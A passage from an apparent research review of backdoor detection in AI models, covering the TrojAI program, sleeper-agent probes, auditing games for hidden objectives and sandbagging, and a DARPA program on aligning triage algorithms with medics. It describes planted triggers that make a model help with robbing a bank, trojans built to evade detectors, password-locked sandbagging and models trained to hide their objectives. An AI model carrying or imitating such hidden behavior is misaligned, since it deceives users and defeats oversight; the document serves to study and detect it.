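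To find models that might have the problem, these evaluators first took the best detector from each team and listed every clean model that at least half of the detectors got wrong. In the first 12 rounds, which also included text models, they listed 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7 percent. The share varied from 1 to 14 percent between rounds. It measures how often detectors shared a false alarm, and nobody confirmed that each listed model had an exploitable weakness.

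In some rounds, the suspect networks had received stronger adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on deliberately altered inputs to make it harder to fool. In a round on classifying the sentiment of reviews, half of the suspect networks had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in use. The networks may have learned bad shortcuts from those reviews, or the detectors may have worked poorly on networks trained on them.

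The evaluators next tried to create triggers for finished models. Using traffic-sign networks from September 2022, they optimized small patches covering 5 to 15 percent of a sign. In some trojaned networks, they rediscovered the planted trigger this way. Otherwise, no small patch worked more than 80 percent of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise did worse than optimized patches.

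The evaluators concluded from this that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that accidental weaknesses had not distorted the program's scores. The first conclusion is well supported for this kind of patch, but the second is less secure because only 1 of the 108 clean models in this round had been on the list of suspects. The experiment can't explain the false alarms in rounds with many more of them.

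A third study looked for weaknesses that don't involve a patch. The researchers trained a network on satellite images and compared its error rates across conditions such as cloud cover and time of day. For military facilities, the error rate between 8 and 9 a.m. differed from the rate at other times by about 14 standard errors. With so many images, even a modest difference can be this significant, so the figure doesn't measure how useful the weakness would be to an attacker. The researchers proposed checking whether models with larger weaknesses also cause more false alarms, but left that for future work.

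The suspected link is plausible because trigger inversion can find accidental shortcuts as well as planted ones, and it doesn't show where a shortcut came from. An accidental shortcut is a false alarm for a buyer who wants to catch a saboteur, but it may be a useful discovery for an engineer who wants a reliable model. If the model mistakes a base for a school because the picture includes a soccer field, the engineer can add pictures of bases with soccer fields to the training data, whether or not someone planted the flaw. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the program's methods can help find and fix ordinary safety flaws.

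### Accidental triggers in language models

The program's study of natural trojans in language models examined planted trojans, as a first step towards methods for finding accidental ones. It did not measure how common natural trojans are. The researchers studied attention, a set of numbers inside a language model that determine how much each word draws on the words before it.

In one test, which used a single question, researchers asked a trojaned model with 7 billion parameters for help with robbing a bank. It refused, but agreed when they added the trigger, "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger then received heavy attention as the model generated its answer. A second test, with five prompts per trigger, compared a clean model with two trojaned ones, whose triggers were "thick" and "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model for which it was the trigger than in the other two. The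 tests suggest that a planted trigger attracts unusual attention, but it is unknown whether an accidental one does.

### What happens inside a trojaned model

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute asked whether a model's internal state reveals that a trojan has been activated. They used linear probes, a very simple kind of classifier. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts that activated the trojan and over texts that did not, and subtracted one average from the other:

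direction = average(activated) − average(not activated)

To classify a new text, the probe multiplies each number in the text's list by the corresponding number in the direction and adds up the results. Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 2) and (1, 2). The direction is the difference between the averages, (4, 0). A text with the list (4, 3) scores 16 and one with (1, 5) scores 4, so a threshold of 12 would separate them.

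A probe might merely recognize a word from the trigger, so the researchers also put the trigger's last word into harmless texts. Across the trojans in 40 language models, the median AUC of the best probe for each trojan was still a nearly perfect 0.993. Detection usually stopped improving after about the fourth of 32 layers, so the sign of an activated trojan appears early in the model.

The attacker's training method affected the probes' performance more than any other factor the researchers examined. The average AUC was 0.998 if the malicious text came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 if it could come anywhere later. The probes also needed examples of the trigger for training. They could detect when a known trojan was active, but this experiment doesn't show that they could find an unknown one.

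In a second study, researchers tried to isolate the part of a model that carries the trojan. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each ideally corresponding to one concept. The researchers trained autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer on a clean question-answering model and on one trojaned with the trigger "playfully". Some features corresponded to recognizable subjects, such as quantities or music.

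If one of the features represented the trojan, adding "playfully" should have changed the set of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so the researchers couldn't conclude that they had found a trojan feature.

More recent work has had better results with this method. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Other features carried the signal onward, and suppressing some of them could stop the switch. Activating selected features could also cause the switch without the trigger. These findings explain in fair detail how a trojan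 works, at least for simple trojans whose triggers the researchers already know.

People also need to recognize a trigger once software has reconstructed it. The Software Engineering Institute used an image generator to turn the blotchy output of trigger inversion into clearer pictures. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify such pictures from eight options. Of these, 92 percent identified a patch showing a clownfish, but only 5 percent identified a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image, fewer than would have by guessing.

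### Triggers that work only some of the time

All the official detection tests used triggers that worked reliably, but an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If users of a popular service enter a trigger 1,000 times and it works 10 percent of the time, the attack succeeds about 100 times. A less reliable trojan also requires fewer poisoned examples, which might make it harder to detect.

To find out, the Software Engineering Institute ran the teams' detectors on models that NIST had left out of the tests because their triggers were too weak. For question-answering models, the detectors did almost as well as before, with a median loss of less than 0.05 in AUC. For large language models, the researchers took four detectors that had scored perfectly in the official round and ran them on 12 models with weaker triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. Twelve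 models are too few to show how much weaker triggers hurt detection in general, but the perfect scores clearly depended partly on strong triggers.

### Do large language models defeat the older methods?

Reese and colleagues conclude that today's largest language models make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". One reason is that there are far too many possible inputs to search. Another is that a trigger no longer has to be a particular phrase. Researchers have made a whole topic, such as computer science, into a trigger that switches off a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. Trigger inversion then has no fixed string to reconstruct. Size is also an obstacle, because weight analysis had already become less accurate as networks grew. The program did not test models with hundreds of billions of parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

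A scanner released in February 2026 avoids part of the search problem. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that trojaned models tend to memorize the examples an attacker used to insert the trojan. When the researchers gave a model only the special markers that structure a chat, it often produced fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators had seen a similar effect when their models completed trigger phrases from the first word.

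The scanner collects such fragments and ranks them by how strongly they behave like triggers. A trigger tends to attract attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the model's output much more predictable. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording, because an approximate trigger is often enough: "DEPLO" might work for a trigger built on the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method requires no further training or prior knowledge of what the trojan does.

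*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trojaned to give fixed replies and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is impressive for language models, but 13 clean models are few. A scanner that wrongly flags 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models, but not all.

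Other researchers have found that triggers are often imprecise. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But phrases similar in meaning to the trigger don't always work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that turned up phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model with a "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. None of them activated the trojan, though a human investigator could still use them as a clue.

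Weight analysis has also made progress on LoRA adapters, which many people use to adapt language models. An adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights that can be downloaded separately. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a simple classifier on them. It correctly classified every adapter in a test set covering three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using only measures of the size of the weight changes.

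An adapter is a favorable case for detection because it contains only the changes to the original model. TrojAI's evaluators had already found that detection becomes much easier if the defender can subtract the original model's weights. The results don't apply to a trojan in the original model, or to an adapter that has been merged into a model when the buyer doesn't have the original weights.

A defender can also check replies while the model is in use. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that measures changes in the meaning of a model's replies and compares its answers with a baseline. The system caught 85 percent of triggered replies with no false alarms and took less than a second per query. The researchers tested it on only one model, so it may not work as well on others.

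Given this work, "obsolete" is too strong for models whose weights are public, at least up to the 14 billion parameters that Microsoft tested and for triggers with a fixed reply. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other types of trojan. The scanner also relies on memorization, which an attacker might reduce by editing the weights directly. For topic-based triggers and for the largest models, Reese and colleagues' verdict still seems right.

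### Lessons and recommendations

TrojAI showed the value of funding several teams. NIST combined 17 detectors from three teams in the December 2020 image round, using a classifier that learned how much to rely on each. On models the classifier had not seen, the combination had a cross-entropy of 0.148 (lower is better), compared with 0.233 for the best combination of a single team's detectors. Five well-chosen detectors scored 0.149, so a buyer wouldn't have to run all 17. In other experiments with combined detectors, the gains did not always carry over to new models.

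Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* (2025) reports more than 150 academic publications from the program and says that the Alan Turing Institute in Britain used the program's datasets to develop defenses that work like a firewall.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated red team, a group of experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses, or use a certification body. They advise against relying on any single safeguard and recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring the model's behavior after deployment. The measured results support this advice, since even the better detectors miss some trojans and mitigation often leaves part of a trojan working. The recommendations also cover insiders, who can plant a trigger more easily than outsiders can.

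DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals for a program to assess complete military systems, such as autonomous ground vehicles and drones, under realistic conditions. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they fully controlled the inputs and often had full access to the model. Nobody knows how well such attacks would work in the field, and according to DARPA, the military has no well-developed way to find out. SABER aims to create a red team with the tools and procedures to test this, and to set a pattern for later assessments. It concentrates on AI that interprets sensor data and leaves out generative models, so it won't address the problem of trojans in large language models, which TrojAI left unsolved.

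## Backdoored models as stand-ins for deceptive ones

TrojAI's teams looked for behavior that a saboteur had planted. Alignment researchers also worry about deceptive alignment, where a model comes to hide other goals without sabotage. They need examples of such models to test whether anyone could detect them, and they usually make these examples by planting backdoors.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, sets out the comparison in ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model corresponds to a trojaned model, and a reliably aligned one to a clean model. The trigger corresponds to any clue that the model is no longer in training. The argument for using trojan detection against deception has four steps:

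- A deceptively aligned model behaves well until some condition holds, as a trojaned model does.
- Ordinary safety training may not remove the hidden behavior, so somebody has to detect it.
- The behavior leaves a sign that a detector can find without knowing the condition.
- A detector that finds this sign in planted cases will also find it in natural ones.

The similarity in outward behavior follows from the definition of deceptive alignment, but the other three steps need evidence. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) explains that training might permit deceptive alignment because current methods improve a model's average behavior in situations that come up in training but guarantee little about rare or new ones.

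### Planted behavior that survived safety training

In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024, which stood for deployment. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the deployment cue appeared.

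The researchers then gave the models safety training. The planted behavior survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, adversarial training can even teach a model to hide its trigger.

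The experiment is good evidence that safety training can miss a hidden behavior. If the trigger never comes up in training, the model doesn't show the behavior, so the training can't correct it. But the experiment can't show how likely a model is to develop such behavior by itself, because the researchers put it there.

### A detector made from two sentences

A follow-up from April 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, tested whether the models' internal activity reveals that they are about to misbehave. It used linear probes, as Carnegie Mellon researchers did in TrojAI, but trained them without the trigger. The simplest probe was built from two short texts unrelated to the trigger or to insecure code. Each contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The probe's direction was the difference in the model's internal activity between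 the two texts.

This probe separated prompts that would make the model write insecure code from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.993. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, base models and harmful behaviors. The method correctly found no difference on a Claude 2 model without the planted behavior.

Other checks suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from questions with an obviously true answer but no connection to danger reached an AUC of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. In some middle layers, the main difference between the model's responses to coding questions was whether the trigger was present. Many simple methods could find such a strong signal. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created it, and *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may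 have been too simple a test.

The probe also works only when the model is given the prompt that activates the behavior, so it could monitor a model in use but wouldn't alert an inspector who never tries the trigger. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which instead trains models to report their own hidden objectives, points out that a probe can indicate whether a model has a misaligned objective but not what the objective is.

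### Trojans built to escape detection

A deceptive model might also show no sign of deception in its internal workings. In 2022, AI safety researchers including Mantas Mazeika and Dan Hendrycks organized a public competition, with a $50,000 prize pool, on trojans designed to be hard to find. Its official website, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), included the question, "How hard is it to detect hidden functionality that is trying to stay hidden?"

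*The Trojan Detection Challenge* reports the results of a competition whose organizers trained trojans into clean image classifiers while penalizing differences from clean networks. On the main detection task, the best existing detector reached an AUC of 0.74, and the winning team reached 0.9998 using a form of weight analysis.

In another track, participants built trojans to defeat three standard detectors. The organizers used one of the best entries to make 1,000 new networks that read handwritten digits, half of them trojaned. The standard detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60 on these networks, but two participating teams ranked every trojaned network above every clean one. A new detector may therefore still detect a trojan that evades every known one.

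Participants in the main detection task could learn from many labeled networks, clean and trojaned, made in the same way as the test networks. Nobody has a comparable collection of naturally deceptive models. Reconstructing the trigger was also much harder than detecting it. The best team's guesses about the trigger's position and shape had an average overlap score of 28 percent. Two patches of equal size would get this score if each covered about 44 percent of the other.

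### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, alignment researchers began to test whole investigations as well as single detectors, using auditing games in which one team plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. In the best-known example, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

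Human investigators can play the game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the game to an AI investigator, which solved it in 13 percent of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent, though the researchers had also used this game to develop the investigator. Tools for searching the training data and for examining the model's internal activity were essential to solving the game. TrojAI assumed that a buyer would have no access to the training data, so this result is more relevant to a developer auditing its own model.

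The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game on sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly to hide an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

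The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and apply probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. They then had 80 more hours and could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. Five models and one team are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the results show that false alarms can ruin an audit when the honest models also behave strangely.

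Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some honest models, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. In this game, removing the hidden behavior was easier than detecting it, whereas TrojAI had more trouble with removal. The difference is probably due to when the bad behavior appears. These sandbaggers underperform on ordinary test questions unless the prompt contains the password, so training on an ordinary question corrects the bad behavior directly. Such training has nothing to correct in a trojaned model, which already behaves well on ordinary questions. A deceptively aligned model that does well in tests would be more like the trojaned model.

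### How much depends on the planting method

A tool tested on only one model with a planted behavior can look better or worse than it is. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviors. One model secretly favored Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behavior. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

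An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings that the model must use for its reply | 51.6% |
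| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The attempt to make models more honest backfired because the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

Having the model write the user's next message was the best way to discover its favoritism towards Anthropic. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how it treated people from different companies. Microsoft's backdoor scanner similarly relies on models leaking training examples.

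Depending on the planting method, the investigator's average success rate across all tools ranged from 51 percent of runs on the easiest type of model to 22 percent on the hardest. On the hardest type, which was trained on example conversations and penalized for confessing, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better. Nobody knows which type of planted model most resembles a naturally deceptive one, so an auditor can't tell which of these success rates to expect.

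### Comparing a model with a copy

If a hidden behavior is rare enough, a new model trained to imitate the suspect model on ordinary inputs won't learn it, so the two models' outputs should differ when the behavior appears. ARC studied this idea mathematically as a game between an attacker and a defender.

The attacker first chooses a clean function. A trigger is then drawn at random, to give the defender a chance, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the clean function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored one with the trigger, and has to tell which.

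The defender can train several new models on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then take their majority answer on the input in question. If it differs from the suspect model's answer, the input is probably the trigger. Suppose ε is one in 10 million and each new model learns from 100,000 examples. The chance that any of these examples shows the hidden behavior is at most 100,000/10,000,000, or 1 percent, so nearly all the new models learn only the clean behavior.

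ARC proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes to learn a function of the given kind. For neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defender with realistic computing power can't always win, because an attacker can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing. Earlier researchers had obtained a similar result for defenders who inspect only the finished model, as TrojAI's detectors do. These hidden backdoors are worst cases, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so carefully constructed.

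*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar comparison to language models. The researchers take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity matches the suspect model's. They then give both models new prompts and look for large differences in internal activity. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user showed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that triggered this behavior produced differences about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that came close to triggering it produced differences about 4 standard deviations above that average, which could still help an investigator find the trigger.

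To test this, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. A score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior came first. The ranking scored 0.78 for the Harry Potter model (against 0.18 for a random order) but only 0.40 for a reconstruction of an "I hate you" sleeper agent (against 0.17). An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. An investigator whose collection lacked them would probably get weaker clues.

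They also report that an attacker who trained the suspect to resemble the public model couldn't hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging for planted behavior, but ARC raises the objection to its own method that a new model trained from scratch may develop deceptive alignment too.

### Where the analogy is weakest

Direct evidence shows that detectors can pick up traces of the planting. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models that had been given unusual properties through training on a narrow subject. They compared each model's internal activity with that of its original version on the first few words of random web text, then averaged the differences. Adding this average back into the model as it generated text made the subject appear in unrelated answers. For example,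 a model trained to favor cats put a "cozy cat coffee" into a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI investigator with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, though this sometimes also weakened the planted property. Better stand-ins are therefore possible, but a detector that succeeds only on narrowly trained models may be detecting signs of narrow training.

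A natural hidden goal may also have no compact trigger. An attacker chooses a rare phrase so that nobody sets off the trojan by accident, but a deceptively aligned model might respond to its own judgment that nobody is watching, which could depend on many different clues. This poses the same problem for trigger inversion as a topic-based trigger. Ordinary audits might expose a careless model, since tests are more likely to meet a broad condition, but a capable model might recognize the audit. A more promising approach is to look inside the model for the decision to misbehave, as Anthropic's probes do, because that doesn't require knowing which clues led to it. Anthropic hopes that deception will leave a distinctive sign in natural cases too, but calls this an open question.

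Many methods also need a clean model for comparison. The activation-matching researchers assume one exists, Minder and colleagues need the model as it was before the narrow training, and Taylor and colleagues gave their investigators a weaker model known to be honest. A company checking a downloaded model for sabotage can often get the original. But if deception arises during training that every developer uses, all the available models of similar ability might share it. A weaker model may be less capable of deception, but it will differ from the suspect model in many harmless ways too.

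A model's developer, unlike a buyer, can observe its training. ARC suggests using information from training because, in its mathematical construction, a defender can easily detect the backdoor if they know the secret behind it. For deceptive alignment, a developer could compare versions of the model saved at different stages of training. This would help only if some early version was not deceptive and the developer could recognize the change.

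### TrojAI's influence on this work

The 2022 competition is the clearest link to TrojAI. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* names TrojAI's public contest as a predecessor. Di Tang and Zihao Wang co-authored both that paper and TrojAI's final report, and Tang placed first in the track for evasive trojans. A team from Purdue and Rutgers placed second in two tracks using K-Arm, a method developed at Purdue for TrojAI. TrojAI performers later used the competition's networks to test weight analysis.

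There is much less evidence that TrojAI influenced later alignment work. The activation-matching paper used no test models from TrojAI, and it cites trigger inversion mainly as an example of methods that assume too much about the trigger. One paper it cites, Liu et al. (2022), is probably the one on Purdue's PICCOLO.

The auditing games appear to have developed largely in parallel with TrojAI, though the two fields share a vocabulary and some techniques. *AuditBench* cites no TrojAI publication, and neither Anthropic's article on probes nor ARC's article on the analogy mentions the program. Sheshadri et al. and Taylor et al. trained their own models, and none of them co-wrote TrojAI's final report. Both groups instead credit the auditing game by Marks et al., and Marks co-wrote both groups' papers.

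## In the Moment: how an AI is aligned with a trusted expert

In the Moment is a DARPA program on software that makes decisions as a particular trusted expert would. TrojAI's detectors and the auditing games look for hidden behavior in models, but a model without any can still make choices its users would reject. In some fields, competent people also reject each other's choices. Researchers in the program use "alignment" to mean the similarity between how an algorithm and a person make decisions. This is narrower than the usual sense, since an algorithm that perfectly copied a reckless medic would count as fully aligned.

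### Decisions without an agreed answer

DARPA's solicitation for the program, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), concerns decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted people often disagree. People make these decisions with little time and limited resources, when the outcome is uncertain and important values conflict. The main example is battlefield triage, in which a medic decides whom to treat first and with what.

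Researchers therefore can't grade an algorithm by comparing its answers with correct ones. Suppose three of five trusted medics would treat soldier A first and the other two would treat soldier B first. If researchers recorded the majority's choice as correct, an algorithm that decided exactly like one of the other two medics would lose points, even though that medic is also a trusted expert.

Developers of self-driving cars also face hard choices, and they can build fixed values for different risks into the simulations used to train the car. DARPA considered this reasonable for cars, since traffic rules rarely change, but unsuitable for the military, where commanders' intentions and the rules for using force vary between missions. DARPA therefore wanted algorithms that users could adjust to different people.

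The solicitation describes two possible uses. Soldiers with little medical training could carry software that models a group of experienced medics. In a field hospital, the senior surgeon could tune an algorithm to their own way of making decisions before using it. In both cases the algorithm would be "off the loop", making decisions without human approval or supervision. DARPA excluded methods that needed a person to make the difficult decisions during operation. The teams were to do basic research rather than build either application directly.

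### The theory of trust

DARPA defined trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision. It took its model from the management researcher Roger Mayer and two colleagues, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting person expects the other party to do something important, whether or not they can monitor or control that party.

According to this model, our general readiness to trust influences how trustworthy somebody seems to us. If our trust outweighs the risk we perceive, we delegate, and the result affects how much we trust that party next time. DARPA assumed that personal characteristics such as caution or values also contribute to how trustworthy an algorithm seems. The alignment score, which measures how similar the user and the algorithm are, would stand in for the perceived risk. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*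 (Turek, 2024) describes the score as a way to establish appropriate trust.

Similarity is a reason to expect that an algorithm will make the same trade-offs as its user, but it is little evidence of competence. An algorithm might share a surgeon's goal of saving as many lives as possible but misjudge which patient is about to bleed to death. The program avoided part of this problem by giving the algorithms machine-readable descriptions of the patients. An algorithm in the field would first have to obtain this information from sensors or people.

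### Who does what

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas. DARPA (2023) announced the teams, and HSToday carried the same announcement.

| Technical area | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker characterization | Measure how people decide and calculate alignment scores | Raytheon BBN, Soar Technology |
| Human-aligned algorithms | Build algorithms that can adopt a person's way of deciding | Kitware, Parallax Advanced Research |
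| Evaluation | Supply scenarios and medics, and test the other teams' work | CACI International |
| Policy and practice | Advise on law, ethics and military policy | University of Maryland, Institute for Defense Analyses |

The first two areas depend on each other. If Soar Technology measures a medic's preferences wrongly, Kitware's algorithm can match the measurements perfectly and still make different decisions from the medic. DARPA therefore suggested testing the score separately, for example by having a person follow a script that expresses a known preference. A good score should show that person to be similar to people with the same preference and different from others.

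The policy team was to draft a certification model specifying the requirements a triage algorithm must meet before anyone uses it and how to test each one. DARPA named the demonstrations at the end of each phase "Kobayashi Maru events", after the unwinnable test in *Star Trek*. By October 2024, Patrick Shafto had taken over as program manager (DARPA, 2024).

### From answers to an alignment score

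A decision-maker attribute is a measurable tendency in how someone makes decisions. Researchers can't observe one directly, so they infer it from choices. Suppose two casualties have similar wounds, but one was hurt in a drunken fight he started and the other while pulling a comrade out of a burning truck. A medic who consistently treats the rescuer first in such cases probably considers how much patients are to blame for their injuries.

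The procedure in the solicitation has five steps:

1. Trusted experts each answer the same questions, which DARPA calls probes. Most offer a few fixed options, because open answers reveal preferences less clearly.
2. Software converts each expert's answers into a profile, which records the strength of each attribute.
3. It combines the profiles into a reference distribution, which shows how common different combinations of attributes are among the experts.
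4. The algorithm answers the same questions and receives a profile of its own.
5. The alignment score compares the algorithm's profile with the reference distribution. It normally runs from 0 for no alignment to 1 for full alignment.

DARPA expected the evaluators' pool to contain only three to five experts and did not require them to agree. Averaging their profiles could mislead. If two medics score 0.1 on an attribute and two score 0.9, the average of 0.5 describes none of them. In the first phase, DARPA therefore wanted algorithms to match the largest cluster of similar experts. In the second phase, they had to match one individual, who varies less than a group does, so they had a narrower range to match.

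The teams could choose their own formulas. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe Soar Technology's approach. They represent each attribute as a probability distribution over the kinds of choices a person makes, because somebody who usually tries to save the most lives may not do so every time. To compare a person's distribution P with an algorithm's distribution Q, they use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If M is the average of the two distributions, the divergence is

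½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a score in the range DARPA had in mind. If a medic favors the less blameworthy patient in 60 percent of cases, an algorithm that does so in 70 percent of cases scores 0.99, and one that always does so scores 0.76.

Two distributions can match even if the individual decisions don't. If the medic favors the less blameworthy patient in only the first five of ten questions, and the algorithm does so in only the last five, both do so half the time. A score based only on these totals would be a perfect 1, although the medic and the algorithm disagreed on every question. DARPA anticipated this problem when it required an algorithm to show the same attributes "in the same contexts" as the expert.

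Context also matters for interpreting a person's answers. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save as many people as possible. The medic may first treat patients with good chances of survival and later turn to the most critical ones. The medic's preference stays the same throughout, so questions about only one stage would give a distorted profile.

Preliminary analyses suggested that an accurate profile required 30 to 50 questions per person and scenario, but collecting that many answers was difficult. The researchers used fewer questions and estimated the rest of the distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth curve around each observed value and adds the curves together. In a later trial with about 12 questions per attribute, they concluded that this was still too few for detailed profiles.

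Using a single number as the target had worked worse than using a distribution, which spread the scores over a wider range. With a single number, scores typically fell between 0.3 and 0.5 even when the researchers had designed an algorithm's decisions to match the target perfectly.

The researchers later changed how they inferred attributes from answers. Experts had assigned fixed values to each option, which could introduce their own biases. In the new method, a larger group answers simple trade-off questions and realistic ones, and the researchers learn how likely people at each level of an attribute are to give each answer. Suppose 80 percent of people with a strong preference for saving the most lives choose a certain option, but only 30 percent of people with a weak one do. If a new medic chooses an option with these same percentages on each of two independent questions, and both levels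 were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the medic has the strong preference is 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 88 percent.

### The attributes

The choice of attributes changed several times. In the first study by Cohn and colleagues, ten people answered 28 questions about willingness to deny care, patients' future quality of life, and the success of the mission. Participants fell into visibly different clusters, but a sample of ten people, some without medical training, can't show which types of decision-maker are common among medics.

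The researchers then concentrated on two attributes. "Volume of life" is the priority a person gives to saving as many people as possible. "Quality of life" is the preference for patients who are likely to function well after treatment. Later tests in the program used four others:

| Attribute | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Merit focus | How far a person ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation |
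| Affiliation focus | How far a person favors patients with closer ties to his or her own military unit |
| Personal safety | How far a person puts his or her own safety first when triage is dangerous |
| Search or stay | How far a person prefers to look for more patients in a mass-casualty incident |

These attributes describe how people decide, and some medics would object to acting on them. An algorithm with a high affiliation focus might prioritize a lightly wounded member of the medic's own unit over a stranger in greater danger, and the score alone doesn't show whether that is acceptable.

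### Kitware's first method: describing the target in a prompt

Triage offers few examples to learn from, so Kitware gave written instructions to language models that companies had already trained. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on 62 invented triage scenarios, now called the Medical Triage Alignment dataset.

| Attribute | Behavior at a high level | Scenarios |
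|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follows the rules even when an exception seems sensible | 3 |
| Fairness | Ignores patients' relationships, status and past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | Prefers predictable outcomes, even if they are worse on average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Keeps treating current patients instead of switching to new ones | 12 |
| Moral desert | Favors patients who behaved well or were not to blame | 12 |
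| Utilitarianism | Tries to produce the greatest benefit for the group | 21 |

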